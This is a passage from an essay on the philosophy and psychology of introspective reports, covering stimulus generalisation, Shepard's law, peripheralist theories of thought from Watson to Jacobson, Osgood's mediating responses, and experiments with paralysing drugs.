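A larger gap concerns the word "like". To report a likeness, the speaker must respond to it. But the speaker knows nothing about his brain processes, and Smart denied that the experience itself is orange, so it is hard to see what the speaker could compare. Smart's answer works only if people can report a likeness without being able to say what it consists in, and he was "not sure whether this is so or not". He credited the underlying objection to the philosopher Max Black and considered it the strongest he had to meet.

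### Responding to a likeness without knowing what is alike

Pigeons respond to similarities that they cannot describe. In an experiment published in 1956, the psychologists Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish rewarded pigeons with food for pecking a key lit by a single wavelength of light. For some birds this was 550 nanometres, which people see as a yellowish green. The food came only occasionally, so the birds kept pecking long after it stopped. Guttman and Kalish then withheld the food and lit the key with other wavelengths in an irregular order. The birds pecked most at or near the wavelength they had learned, and less the further the light was from it in either direction.

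Nobody had taught these birds to treat neighbouring colours as similar. A simple explanation is that the new light affected a bird's eyes and brain in partly the same way as the old one, and the bird pecked more when the overlap was greater. It would not have had to compare the two lights or remember the first. If the same happens with words, Smart's speaker does not have to make a comparison either, because the resemblance between his present state and the one in which he learned "orange" is enough to bring the word back.

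Honig and Urcuioli (1981), in *The legacy of Guttman and Kalish (1956)*, reviewed the 25 years of research that followed the 1956 study. One experiment from that period, reported in *Color-naming functions for the pigeon* (Wright and Cumming, 1971), came closer to naming. Six pigeons learned to match the wavelength on a centre key by choosing between two side keys. Occasionally the centre key showed a new wavelength, and the birds had to choose between two familiar colours that didn't match it exactly. Wright and Cumming plotted how often the birds chose each colour to find the wavelength at which one choice gave way to the other. A speaker who knows "orange" and "yellow" faces a similar choice when they see a colour in between.

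### Shepard's law and a worked example

Wavelength is a poor measure of likeness, because equal steps in wavelength do not always look equally large. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard measured distance differently. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, explain the method. Researchers record how often people or animals confuse two stimuli, or how similar they judge them to be, and then arrange all the stimuli on a map with similar ones close together. The procedure assumes that similarity falls with distance on the map, but not how fast. For shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals, and colours seen by both people and pigeons, Shepard found that it fell approximately exponentially:

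G(d) = exp(−kd)

Here d is the distance on the map between a new stimulus and the one used in training, and k sets how steeply the response declines with distance. G(d) is the strength of the response as a fraction of its strength to the training stimulus, so G(0) = 1. With k = 1, each unit of distance reduces G to about 37 per cent of its previous value.

Shepard also argued that an ideal learner should generalise in this way. Suppose a bird eats a berry and falls ill. Other berries may be harmful too, but the bird does not know how broad the harmful kind is. A berry that looks almost identical to the first will belong to nearly any kind that includes it, whereas a very different berry will belong only if the kind is very broad. The chance that a new berry is harmful therefore falls as its difference from the first grows, and under many assumptions about the size of such kinds the fall is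 close to exponential.

The numbers in this after-image example are invented. Suppose that k = 1 and that the woman's state lies at distance 0.5 from the state in which she learned "orange" and 1.5 from the one in which she learned "yellow". Suppose also that she chooses each word with probability proportional to its strength. Lee, Wills and Schlegelmilch (2026), in *Is Generalization General?*, credit this ratio rule to Luce and apply it to judgments between two categories.

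| Word | Distance | Strength, exp(−d) | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| "orange" | 0.5 | 0.61 | 73% |
| "yellow" | 1.5 | 0.22 | 27% |

She says "orange" about 73 per cent of the time, since 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.22) ≈ 0.73. If k were 2, the figure would rise to 88 per cent. People may well differ in k, the rate of decline. A study of learned fear, *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour*, uses the same exponential formula but gives each person their own rate.

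The model also has a weakness, because only the difference between the two distances affects the choice. If the state lay at distances 3.5 and 4.5, the strengths would drop to 0.03 and 0.01, yet the rule would still give "orange" 73 per cent of the time. A real speaker would probably say that she had no word for what she saw. The model therefore needs a minimum strength below which it produces no word.

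### How far the law can be trusted here

Shepard's law describes responses to outer stimuli. To apply it to an after-image, one must also assume that the after-image affects the brain much as a seen colour does.

Even for outer stimuli, the evidence has gaps. Chater and Vitányi point out in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* that Shepard's data measured how easily items are confused, which is not quite the same as how readily people extend what they have learned about one item to another. Most of the data also came from small sets of simple stimuli. Marjieh and colleagues addressed both problems with pictures of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 of each. They analysed earlier ratings of how similar the pictures were. To test generalisation, they asked 2,406 new participants how likely it was that the animal in one picture had a made-up enzyme if the animal in another had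 it.

Across 605,019 judgments, the exponential curve fitted the data well, with an average correlation of 0.96 after correction for noise. But the answers to the two questions agreed only partly, with correlations of 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables. The distance between two things therefore depends partly on what people are asked to judge about them, so a distance measured in one task may not predict the words people choose in another.

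Children learn colour words in contrast to one another, but Shepard's formula describes learning from a single stimulus. He noted that rewarding one stimulus and not another could change the shape of the curve. Lee and colleagues taught people to give one answer to a lighter grey rectangle and another to a darker one, then tested them on eight greys. Earlier studies of this kind had found two main patterns. Some participants respond most strongly near the grey they learned. Others follow a rule such as "the darker, the more likely", so they respond most strongly to the darkest grey, even though they never saw it in training. "Orange" presumably follows the first pattern, but "intense" may follow the second, since a patient who suffers a pain far worse than any he felt while learning the word will call it intense without hesitation.

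### Learning to say "it looks"

Generalisation alone would make the woman say "there is an orange patch on the wall". This is false, and adults with after-images rarely say it. Place saw that a complete explanation also had to show how speakers distinguish situations in which their usual descriptions fit from those in which they do not. It had to show, too, how they learn to put "it looks" or "it seems" before a description that may not fit.

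Suppose a boy stares at a blue lamp, turns to the wall and announces an orange spot. His mother can see that there is no spot and tells him so. He tries to point to it, but it slides away as his eyes move. It follows him to the ceiling and remains for a while when he closes his eyes. Real orange spots do none of these things. He could learn from this as follows:

1. The after-image puts him in a state like the one that orange things produce, so the word "orange" comes to him.
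2. The spot moves with his eyes and persists when they close.
3. When he says "there is an orange spot" under these conditions, others correct him. When he says it about a spot that stays where it is, they agree.
4. When he says "I see an orange spot, but it isn't really there", they accept it.

After enough such episodes, the likeness still determines which colour word he uses, but the spot's odd behaviour determines whether he says "there is" or "I see". His mother can teach him this without access to the after-image, because she can inspect the wall, saw him stare at the lamp, and can stare at it herself. She therefore has much better evidence than a parent has about a child's toothache.

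Smart used a similar example, a patch of light that moves with the eyes. He described the change from describing the wall to reporting an experience as inhibition. The speaker is tempted to describe the wall but has learned not to, and he uses the words of the withheld description in his report. Smart offered this as an answer to Wittgenstein's demand for public criteria. Other people can check whether the speaker uses "orange" correctly of outer things, and he relies on that use when he describes his experience.

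Withdrawing a claim arguably falls short of reporting an experience. A farmer who says "it looks like rain" is usually making a cautious statement about the weather, and he will drop it if the clouds clear. The woman, however, keeps to her statement even though she is certain that the wall is white. She could learn to do this from a listener who wants to know how things look, whatever is there. An optician, for example, asks which of two lenses makes the letters sharper, already knowing that the letters have not changed.

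Neither Place nor Smart supported this story with observations of children. The story shows that children could learn the phrases through ordinary correction, but whether they do is a question for developmental psychologists.

### Looks and mental images

After-images suit the account unusually well, because the conditions that produce them are public and the spot moves with the eyes, which shows that it is not on an outer object. How things look is also fairly easy to explain. A straight stick half under water looks bent. Moving the eyes does not reveal the illusion, since the bend stays on the stick and everybody sees it. The child learns that the stick is straight by running a hand along it or pulling it out. Speakers must therefore learn to use "it looks" from several kinds of correction, because no single sign covers every case. However, the teacher sees the same bend as the child and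 so has a good idea of what the child is describing.

Place's example was a stationary light that appears to move. He wrote that to explain the report, a physiologist only has to show that the brain process behind it is of the sort that normally occurs when the person watches a moving object. Whether the two brain processes are alike can therefore be investigated, and if they turned out to have nothing relevant in common, the explanation would fail.

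Mental images are harder for this account to explain. A man on holiday pictures his kitchen and says that the kettle is to the left of the stove. He learned these words from real kitchens, so the account requires that picturing a kettle affect him somewhat as seeing one does. Such a similarity can be expected with an after-image, because the lamp has altered the eye, but picturing a kettle requires no light. Falk cites a 1968 study by Herrington and Schneidau on how imagery affects the brain's electrical response to a visual stimulus. The account needs recordings of this kind because an investigator can compare them without asking the man whether picturing is like seeing.

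It is also harder to teach words for images. A parent can say "picture the kitchen" but cannot see whether the child has done so. The parent cannot find out by asking where the kettle is, because a child who knows the answer can give it without picturing anything. Children have less trouble learning not to say "there is a kettle" when they are only picturing one, because they can often change an image at will and it does not interfere with seeing what is in front of them.

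### Dreams and Malcolm's doubts

A boy wakes up and says there was a dog on his bed. His father tells him he dreamed it, and in time the boy learns to begin such stories with "I dreamed that". The lesson resembles the one about the lamp, except that the boy is now awake and talking about the past. His state on waking is more like remembering a dog than seeing one. If he is generalising from past memories, that could explain his words, but it would not show that anything happened in his mind during the night.

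The American philosopher Norman Malcolm emphasised this gap in *Dreaming* (1959), which Falk also cites. Malcolm argued that a person who is sound asleep cannot make judgments, and that the idea of verifying that he does makes no sense. If the sleeper showed that he understood "I am asleep", he would show that he was not fully asleep. Malcolm traced the use of the word "dream" to people who wake up, tell a story as though it had happened, and find that it did not. He concluded that nothing could count as finding out whether such a person had the experience during sleep or only woke with the impression of having had it.

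Place regarded this as an example of anti-realism, the view that a statement's meaning depends partly on how people verify it, and he credited Hilary Putnam with refuting it in 1962. Malcolm had held that scientists who use eye movements as a test for dreaming give the word a new meaning. Putnam replied that they could be learning more about the same thing, just as doctors can find a new test for a disease without changing what its name means. Later research also weakened Malcolm's premise about sleepers. From 1975, Keith Hearne in England and Stephen LaBerge in the United States recorded people who knew they were dreaming and signalled it with agreed eye movements while other recordings showed they were asleep. Malcolm could have answered that these people were not sound asleep, but this would have made his claim true largely by definition.

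The explanation of how people learn to report their dreams does not depend on whether Malcolm was right about dreaming. It requires a state on waking that resembles memory, and Malcolm accepted that people can have an impression on waking. If he was right, a dream report does not report a state that occurred during sleep. If he was wrong, an explanation of the report must also include whatever connects it to the dream, and that connection can fail.

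### Alike in what respect?

Critics of the topic-neutral description can extend Smart's own worry by pointing out that saying one state is like another, without saying how, tells the listener almost nothing. Any two states are alike in countless ways. The woman's after-image and her sight of an orange, for example, may both have occurred indoors and before lunch.

The two states must be alike in some respect, but the pigeons suggest that the speaker does not have to know what it is, because past lessons can select it. For example, she heard "orange" used for fruit, crayons and traffic cones, which differ in shape, size and smell. Only the effects of their colour were present every time, so only these came to control the word.

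People, too, can respond to differences they cannot describe. Animals trained to respond to one stimulus but not to a similar one often respond most strongly to a third, which differs slightly more from the unrewarded stimulus than the rewarded one does. This effect is called peak shift. Livesey and McLaren (2009) found it in people early in a test, and in one experiment it was related to participants' inability to say how the two training stimuli differed. Later in the test, their responses changed to a pattern that suggested a rule they could put into words. The stimuli were external, so the result does not directly show that people can do the same with inner states. But it removes Smart's general doubt about whether people can respond to likenesses without being able to say how the things are alike.

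A version of Chomsky's complaint about Skinner still applies. If the only evidence that two states are alike is that the speaker uses the same word for both, the likeness does not explain the word. An investigator would have to measure the likeness separately. The woman could adjust a coloured light until it matched her after-image. The investigator could then use other people's judgments to find how far this light lies from typical orange and typical yellow, and predict which word she will use. Matching also depends on how things look to her, so the measurement would not be wholly independent. But the prediction could turn out wrong, and the explanation has to be testable in this way to add anything to the fact that she uses the word.

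### The felt quality

Some philosophers object that the topic-neutral description leaves out what matters most, which is how the experience feels. When the woman says "orange", she seems to be describing a quality present to her now, not just saying how her state relates to others.

Smart replied that the experience does have properties. If it is a brain process, it has all the properties of that process. But people who say that one experience is like another don't mention these properties or need to know them. He thought this explained why nobody seems able to pin down the qualities of "raw feels". The reports are colourless in the way the word "someone" is, since it doesn't specify the person's height or profession.

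Smart's treatment of colour made the reply more vulnerable than it had to be. He explained "red" through people's ability to tell things apart. A normal observer could easily pick a red thing out of a heap of lettuce leaves, but not out of a heap of geranium petals. Place objected that this account says only that people can distinguish red things from green ones, not how their colours differ. He preferred to treat colours as physical properties of surfaces and lights, and noted that Smart had come round to this view. On this view, the woman's report mentions a real colour, but it is a property of oranges, not of her experience.

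A defender of felt qualities can still object, using an argument by Saul Kripke that Levine recounts in *On Leaving Out What It's Like*. A person who thinks he is imagining water that is not H₂O is really imagining some other liquid that superficially resembles water. A similar explanation does not work for pain, because a state that seems just like pain to the person who has it is pain. This raises a problem for describing pain as whatever is like the state that a pinprick causes. If the states are alike only in their causes and effects, it seems that a state could fit the description without hurting. If they are alike in how they feel, the description reintroduces the quality that Smart wanted to do without.

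This is a serious objection to Smart's analysis as an account of what pain is, but a much weaker objection to the explanation of why people say what they say. Suppose two people's colour experiences differ in quality, so that oranges look to one of them the way limes look to the other. If both learned "orange" from the same fruit and crayons, and each has an after-image that resembles his own past experiences of those things, both will say "orange", whether or not Smart's analysis leaves something out.

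### Identifying a state by its circumstances

In *Introspection*, Levin defends a position close to Place's and Smart's. Levin argues that people identify introspected states by the external circumstances in which they occur, and that the states need not reveal their nature to the person who has them. But those circumstances do not define the words for these states. Similarly, doctors first identified Lyme disease through cases around Lyme, Connecticut, but the name does not mean "disease that people catch in Lyme", and patients elsewhere can have it.

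This view avoids one difficulty with Smart's formula. The woman need not be saying anything about oranges when she reports her after-image. Oranges and crayons helped to fix which state her word picks out. Levin also argues that the view leaves room for experiences that people cannot put into words. One would expect such experiences if a state never occurred in circumstances that speaker and listener could both recognise.

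Circumstances alone still don't explain how the woman describes her after-image, because she is looking at a white wall when she has it. If she identifies her state through oranges, that must be because it resembles the state oranges usually cause. The view therefore depends on resemblance as much as Smart's does, and stimulus generalisation can help to explain both.

Many aches, such as headaches, have no typical external cause either. At David Armstrong's suggestion, Place came to accept that speakers can also describe an experience by what it inclines them to say or do, such as hold their head or lie down in a dark room.

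Place thought that some statements about one's own mind do not depend on likeness. Someone who says "I believe it will rain" is also asserting that it will rain. On Place's view, a belief is largely a readiness to make such assertions, so making the statement helps to make it true. "I want coffee" is similar, because people commonly use it to ask for coffee. A speaker can say either without detecting any resemblance between their present state and an earlier one.

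## The proposal that we report small bodily responses

Stimulus generalisation can explain why the man on the train still says "counting" after counting in silence, but only if something in him at that moment resembles counting aloud. Peripheralists think this is a slight movement of his speech muscles, and that feedback from it prompts his report. He shows no behaviour that others could watch, so he does not infer from such behaviour that he was counting.

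### What Watson claimed

Watson had a practical reason for wanting thoughts to be movements. In *Image and Affection in Behavior*, a lecture given at Columbia University in April 1913, he described a man who spends days wondering whether to borrow a thousand dollars and go abroad. An observer might notice that the man eats less and smokes more, but could not tell whether he is planning the trip or regretting past sins. If the brain can produce such thoughts without a matching bodily event, behaviourists can study only the stimuli a person receives and the responses that eventually follow.

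Watson responded by denying that there are any "centrally initiated processes". He said that between a question and a delayed answer, a person engages in implicit behaviour, meaning small movements, chiefly of the larynx. He admitted that nobody yet had a method of observing it. In a footnote he allowed that a few people might occasionally have images, but he thought these mattered as little to their thinking as a few extra hairs on their heads.

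His case against images relied partly on the failure of the psychologists Angell and Fernald to find objective evidence that people differ in their type of imagery. Washburn (1916) replied that one could deny all conscious processes on the same grounds, since an outsider who studied only her movements could not explain why a certain vapour smelled of kerosene to her.

Watson treated feelings the same way. He suggested that pleasantness and unpleasantness come from receptors in the sex organs and related areas, or from glands. He had spent years looking without success for constant bodily changes that accompany pleasant and unpleasant objects, and concluded that he had probably recorded from the wrong organs. A theory becomes hard to test if its defender can explain each failed recording by naming another organ.

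Watson stated the claim about thought more bluntly in his 1919 textbook. Otis (1920), who attacked the book, quoted its statement that "thought is the action of language mechanisms", meaning certain muscles. At a 1920 symposium on whether thinking was merely that, Watson (1920) answered in *Is Thinking Merely the Action of Language Mechanisms* that it was not. He said he had exaggerated to make the point clear to elementary students. He held that people think with the whole body. Deaf signers use their fingers and arms, people who have lost the larynx use other muscles, and a shrug can replace a word. He still concluded that thinking is "largely a verbal process", but no longer treated any particular muscle as essential.

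The revised claim is more plausible but also harder to refute, because if a person keeps thinking while the tongue is still, some other muscle may have taken over. Watson proposed testing it by binding the fingers and arms of a deaf signer and giving him an arithmetic problem. He added that the experimenter would probably also have to restrain the eyes, the head and the muscles between the ribs.

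The psychologist Edward Titchener asked how a behaviourist could know that thinking occurs at all, and Watson replied that he inferred it. Suppose a man fumbles for two minutes with a cigarette case that has a hidden spring, takes it into an empty room, and comes out half an hour later with the case open. We would assume that he kept fumbling until it opened. Similarly, children think aloud and some adults move their lips, so other adults presumably do the same thing on a smaller scale. The comparison makes it reasonable to believe that some process continues in silence. It does not show that the process is muscular, because it is still an open question whether the man needs his tongue to reach a conclusion in the way he needs his hands to open the case.

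Watson also compared reporting one's thoughts with reporting that one is laying bricks. He allowed that people can do both, but thought neither report was good enough for science. For example, a golfer insists that he never takes his eye off the ball when a film shows that he does, and he cannot even say how he holds his hands.

This comparison raises a problem for Watson's own theory. The man on the train can say which numbers he reached, though he knows almost nothing about how his tongue moved. He can hear himself when he counts aloud, but when he counts silently he would have only faint feedback from his muscles. A peripheralist can reply that this feedback may control the man's words even though he cannot describe the movements, just as Guttman and Kalish's pigeons responded to wavelengths without being able to describe them. That is possible, but the peripheralist needs evidence that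 the feedback differs from one number to the next.

Unpublished recordings by Watson's colleague Karl Lashley seemed to supply it. Lashley recorded tongue movements in two dimensions on a smoked drum. When a person whispered a sentence and then merely thought it, the two tracings had the same form and differed only in size. But if the person did other work in between, the two tracings no longer resembled each other. This did not worry Watson, since people can also write the same word while holding the pen in a dozen different ways. However, the person would presumably have reported thinking the same sentence both times. If quite different movements can accompany the same sentence, then either their feedback has something in common that the tracings did not capture, or the report depends on something other than the movements.

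### Lashley's conscious machine

Lashley (1923), in *The Behavioristic Interpretation of Consciousness*, thought behaviourists had been too timid. Many of them admitted that consciousness exists and then refused to study it. He preferred to show that a physical system could meet every description of consciousness that introspective psychologists gave.

Lashley imagined a machine that can do whatever a person's muscles and glands do and can respond to its own activity. When light with a wavelength of 680 nanometres enters its eyes, its pupils contract, its eyes converge, its internal organs change, and it says "I see a red light." At 520 nanometres it reacts differently and says "I see a green light." If someone asks it to describe the colour, it reacts to its own earlier reactions. It can respond only to their overall pattern, not to a single muscle or gland, so it can distinguish red from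 green but cannot analyse either. In Lashley's view, this is all that people can truthfully say about the quality of a sensation.

The machine also illustrates why people report some events and not others. If a brush touches the machine's case while the machine is reading, a limb scratches the spot and the reading continues. A pinprick interrupts the reading, turns the eyes and produces "ouch". Lashley held that an event becomes conscious when it enters the dominant pattern of activity, which involves speech and gesture.

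He called the details "highly speculative", as the colour example illustrates. Bodily reactions could explain how people tell red from green only if they differed reliably between the two colours, and he cited no recordings showing that they do. Pupils, for instance, contract to bright light of any colour. Red and green light also affect the retina differently before any bodily reaction occurs, so the brain could use that difference directly.

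Lashley was also a less thorough peripheralist than Watson. He described the theory that people who introspect are reacting to their proprioceptors, but conceded that behaviourists had not proved it. His dominant pattern includes "complex cerebral integrations" as well as movements. By 1951 he was arguing against the idea that feedback from each movement triggers the next one. A musician's fingers can make up to 16 strokes a second, which is too fast for a signal to travel from the finger to the brain and back between strokes.

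### Recordings from muscles

Watson had expected the necessary instruments to take a long time to develop, but within ten years the physiologist Edmund Jacobson could detect very small electrical changes in muscle. *Task-Specificity of Muscular Responses During Motor Imagery* (Munzert and Krüger, 2018) reviews his experiments of the early 1930s.

In the first study, participants, most of whom had trained in relaxation, lay with electrodes at the right biceps. They began to imagine bending the right arm when a buzzer sounded and relaxed when it sounded again. Electrical activity in the right arm rose on 96 per cent of these trials. Control trials involved tasks such as imagining bending the left arm or left foot, or actually bending them, and the right arm showed no such change on 93 per cent of these. Actually bending the right arm produced between 33 and 410 per cent more activity than imagining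 it, depending on the person. On some trials participants relaxed between the two buzzes so that Jacobson could check that the sound alone was not responsible.

When Edmund Jacobson asked people to imagine lifting a ten-pound weight with the right forearm, activity in the biceps rose on 93 per cent of trials, to several times its level during relaxation. The rise began about 400 milliseconds after the signal to start imagining. In another experiment, with four people, he also measured the arm's movement and found that it bent microscopically.

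Three people whose biceps had responded when they imagined bending the arm then tried to visualise the arm bending. This time their biceps showed no activity, but there was activity around the eyes. Jacobson had found similar eye activity in people who pictured the Eiffel Tower. These results matter for a theory of reports because different muscles were active during two kinds of image that a person might also distinguish in a report. Jacobson also recorded from the tongue and lips, and found activity there when people imagined counting or speaking.

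Louis Max applied the method to deaf people who signed, much as Watson's theory suggested. In work published in 1937, he gave deaf and hearing people abstract problems to solve and recorded muscle activity in their arms and hands. He detected activity in about 84 per cent of the tests with deaf participants and about 31 per cent of the tests with hearing participants. In earlier recordings from deaf sleepers, he had found that bursts of activity in these muscles often coincided with dreams.

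These experiments show that covert movements occur and are often specific to the task, but not that they cause the thoughts or the reports. On the peripheralist account, the instruction produces a slight movement, which produces feedback, which produces the report. But the brain might instead prepare the movement and hold most of it back. The person would then be reporting the preparation, and the activity in the biceps would be a side effect. Both accounts predict activity in the right muscle at the right time. We can't use the 400-millisecond delay to choose between them, because nobody measured when the image began.

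Munzert and Krüger favour the second account. They cite later work that attributes the faint muscle activity to motor commands that the brain has not fully inhibited. Jacobson thought it impossible to relax completely while imagining a movement, but Munzert and Krüger point to more recent studies of mental strength training, in which researchers took care to rule out muscle contraction.

Jacobson also tested a man whose left arm had been amputated above the elbow. When the man imagined bending the missing arm, the remaining part of his left biceps became active on 13 of 14 trials. His brain evidently still sent commands for a movement that could not take place. But the remaining muscle could still contract and stimulate receptors, so this case does not rule out feedback. Later experimenters therefore used paralysis, which can prevent movement while the brain still sends the command.

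### Mediating responses

Psychologists in the 1950s also used covert responses to explain why people use the same word in dissimilar situations. A girl who learned to say "I'm scared" when a dog barked at her later says it the night before an examination. An examination does not look or sound like a dog, so generalisation between the two external stimuli cannot explain why she says it again.

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, developed an answer from Clark Hull's learning theory. Applied to the girl, it goes as follows:

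1. The dog evokes a total reaction. She backs away, her muscles tense and her heart races.
2. Some parts of this reaction, such as the tension, can occur without a dog and do not interfere with whatever else she is doing. Osgood called such a part a mediating response, written r_m.
3. The mediating response produces stimulation of its own, s_m.
4. Her parents teach her to say "scared" while s_m is present, so s_m comes to evoke the word.
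5. Through other unpleasant experiences, examinations come to evoke r_m. This produces s_m, and s_m evokes "scared".

In short, the chain is S → r_m → s_m → R, where S is the examination and R the word.

Osgood was mainly interested in the meaning of words. If a child often hears "spider" in the presence of spiders, part of the reaction to spiders becomes attached to the word, and Osgood identified this part with the word's meaning. Arthur and Carolyn Staats tested a similar idea in 1958. They showed students the names of nationalities, each followed by a spoken word. For one group, pleasant words such as "gift" followed "Dutch" and unpleasant ones such as "bitter" followed "Swedish", while a second group had the reverse. Each group later rated the nationality paired with pleasant words as more pleasant.

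Ratings alone do not reveal a mediating response. In 1962 the Staatses and a colleague paired the word "large" with electric shocks and loud noises. The word came to change the skin's electrical conductance, which depends on sweating, and people with larger changes tended to rate the word as more unpleasant. This is better evidence because the investigators measured a bodily response separately from what people said. But the sweating may only have accompanied a change in the brain that altered the ratings.

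G. Robert Grice studied the second half of the chain using a visible mediating response. In experiments with Davis around 1960, people moved a lever in one direction for some tones and in a different direction for others. A puff of air to the eye followed one of the tones, so people learned to blink at that tone. They then blinked more at another tone if it required the same lever movement than if it required a different one. Making the same response to two stimuli therefore increased generalisation between them. Feedback from the arm could explain this, but so could the decision to move the lever that way, since the two always occurred together.

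The same uncertainty affects the whole theory, which is peripheralist only if r_m is a movement or a secretion. Osgood was willing to treat r_m as a process in the nervous system that need not reach a muscle. In that case "response" and "stimulus" are names for stages of brain activity, and the girl's report depends on a central event. Falk needs this version, along with independent evidence that the central event occurs.

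### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1965 that Osgood's theory of mediating responses adds nothing to the simpler theory it was meant to replace. In the simpler theory, a word acquires its meaning by evoking the response people make to the object it names. This is wrong, since people do not usually run from the word "spider", so Osgood proposed that the word evokes only a fraction of the response.

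Fodor asked how a fraction of a response could give the word its particular meaning. If the same tension occurs in reactions to spiders, wasps and dentists, a word that evokes only this tension could mean any of them. To avoid this ambiguity, Fodor argued, each mediating response must belong to just one total response. But then the two match one to one, and anyone can translate a statement about mediators into one about total responses, or the reverse. The mediational theory differs from the simple one only in that nobody can see the response, so it has the same difficulties in explaining meaning.

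Osgood replied in 1966 that a mediating response is a bundle of components, each of which occurs in many other bundles. His studies of word ratings had suggested three broad dimensions: how good, how strong and how active a thing seems. A few components can distinguish many words, since ten that are each either present or absent allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The bundles for "spider" and "wasp" can then share an unpleasant component and differ in others, and a response learned to one word should transfer to the other to the extent that the bundles overlap. D. E. Berlyne, in the same journal, also denied that the two theories were equivalent.

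Osgood's reply explains how mediators could be both specific and shared. It does not fully answer Fodor, because a supporter of the simple theory could also divide total responses into components. The mediational theory gains an advantage only if investigators can identify the components independently of the behaviour those components are supposed to explain. The Staatses' skin measurements are a small step towards this.

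Fodor's dilemma is also less damaging for some introspective reports than for the meaning of "spider". The girl needs one word for her state before an examination and her state in front of a dog, so the explanation requires only a mediator that occurs in both reactions. But when a man reports that he is picturing a kettle, whatever controls his words must differ from what would occur if he were picturing a teapot, so the explanation does require a specific mediator.

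### Seeing what is not there

Skinner's account of mental images uses neither mediators nor inner pictures. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) he treated seeing as something a person does, and can do when the object is absent. He later called this "seeing in the absence of the thing seen". Conditioning can produce it. A dinner bell that has often preceded food may make a hungry man see food as well as salivate.

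People also picture absent things because it is useful. Skinner imagined a cube painted red on the outside and cut into 27 equal smaller cubes, and asked how many of these have three red faces, two, one or none. Most people who work out the answer (8, 12, 6 and 1) picture the cubes, and getting the answer right rewards them for doing so. Skinner saw no need for a copy of the cube in the head, since somebody would then have to see the copy. On his account, the person does part of what he would do if a cube were in front of him, and he can report doing it.

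It is hard to see how muscles alone could support such a report. Jacobson's recordings suggest that the eyes may move as if following the outline of the imagined object, which could help explain reports of size or position. But suppose the man on holiday pictures a red kettle to the left of his stove, and then a green one in the same place. We have no reason to expect his eyes to move differently, yet he can say which colour he is picturing. Watson might have answered that the man silently says "red" or "green", but that would not explain how someone can choose a paint to match a remembered wall whose colour he cannot name. Skinner avoids this problem because he does not say which organ is at work in seeing what is absent, but for the same reason his account does not support peripheralism.

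Inner speech should be easier for the peripheralist to explain, since it at least has a muscular counterpart. In 2008 Gary Oppenheim and Gary Dell asked people to recite tongue-twisters aloud or silently and to report any slips they noticed. In both conditions the slips tended to produce real words. People also confused similar sounds, such as "r" and "l", more often than dissimilar ones when they spoke aloud, but not when they recited silently. This tendency returned in a later study when people mouthed the words without voicing them. Silent speech therefore seemed to lack some of the detail that even a very small movement of the tongue should have. However, Martin Corley and colleagues found the same tendency in silent speech in 2011, so the result is in dispute.

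A broader objection applies to every theory that tries to explain such cases without inner representations, which are states that stand for something else. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that some tasks are "representation-hungry" because they involve things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible. Nothing in the railway carriage can guide a man who is picturing his kitchen at home. He may also discover that he has pictured the kettle where it stood in his previous kitchen. Explaining this as a mistake seems to require saying that his state represented his current kitchen inaccurately.

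Philosophers such as Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin have to answer this objection today, because they hold that basic forms of thinking have no content that could be true or false. Hutto has suggested that imagining can re-enact earlier perceiving without representing anything. On this view, content enters with public language, so the man makes a mistake when he says where the kettle is, not when he pictures it. Like Skinner's account, this view still needs a difference inside the man between picturing the kettle on the left and picturing it on the right. That difference could lie entirely in the brain, whether or not it counts as a representation.

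## Tests with paralysed muscles and direct stimulation of the brain

If the man on the train can report his silent counting only because his tongue moves slightly, he should have nothing to report once a drug has stopped his tongue. In the 1940s anaesthetists began using such a drug, curare, which was originally a South American arrow poison. It acts where nerves meet the skeletal muscles. The nerves still carry signals from the brain, but the muscles no longer respond. The person cannot speak, swallow or breathe, so somebody has to ventilate the lungs.

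### Awake and unable to move

In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith had his colleagues paralyse him with d-tubocurarine, the active ingredient of curare, to find out whether the drug dulls consciousness as well as stopping movement, as some doctors believed. He received about two and a half times the dose that stops breathing. At first he answered questions with the few muscles he could still move, but then he lost those too. When the drug had worn off, he described what his colleagues had said and done while he could not move, and he reported no lapse of consciousness.

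Smith was only one volunteer, and he had an interest in the result, but his colleagues could check his account of the events in the room. His account is weaker evidence about thinking, which Watson had explained as small movements of the speech muscles. In 1968 Clarence Leuba and his colleagues Birch and Appleton tested that explanation more directly by giving subjects problems while their voluntary muscles were completely paralysed. The subjects gave correct answers after they recovered. If thinking consisted of muscle movements, they could not have worked on the problems while paralysed.

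Both experiments relied on reports made from memory after the speaker's muscles were working again, which weakens them as evidence. A peripheralist can suggest that a paralysed person merely stores the question and solves it once the tongue is free, or that Smith put his experience into words only afterwards. But even then, his tongue would have to move differently depending on whether he had heard a joke or a warning during the paralysis. Something kept that difference while the muscles were still, and it was presumably in the brain.

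Patients can also forget what happened under anaesthesia. Doctors can keep a muscle-blocking drug out of one forearm by inflating a cuff around the arm before the injection. According to *Are we really unconscious in “unconscious” states?* (2022), some patients under anaesthesia deep enough for surgery, by some estimates as many as 44 per cent, squeeze a hand on command with that arm. Often they recall nothing afterwards, so a patient's failure to report anything later is poor evidence that nothing happened. This forgetting does not undermine Smith's report, because he remembered a good deal and remembered it accurately.

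The same technique lets awake people report during paralysis. The newsletter post *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1* describes a 2015 experiment in which Peter Schuller and colleagues paralysed ten volunteers who worked in anaesthesia. The volunteers answered questions with hand signals while the rest of their skeletal muscles were paralysed. They no longer had to rely on memory, but they still had a working forearm, and Watson had already allowed that people may think with their fingers. To explain the answers this way, he would have had to find forearm movements that differed with each thought, including thoughts the volunteers did not signal.

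Schuller, Voss and Barry later published the volunteers' own accounts in *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers* (2024). The volunteers had received two drugs in turn. Succinylcholine felt like "a profound heaviness throughout the body", while rocuronium felt no different from lying comfortably at rest. Both drugs stop movement, but succinylcholine first makes muscle fibres twitch and excites the stretch receptors in them, which may explain the heaviness. So peripheral events probably do control some reports, as one would expect of reports about the muscles.

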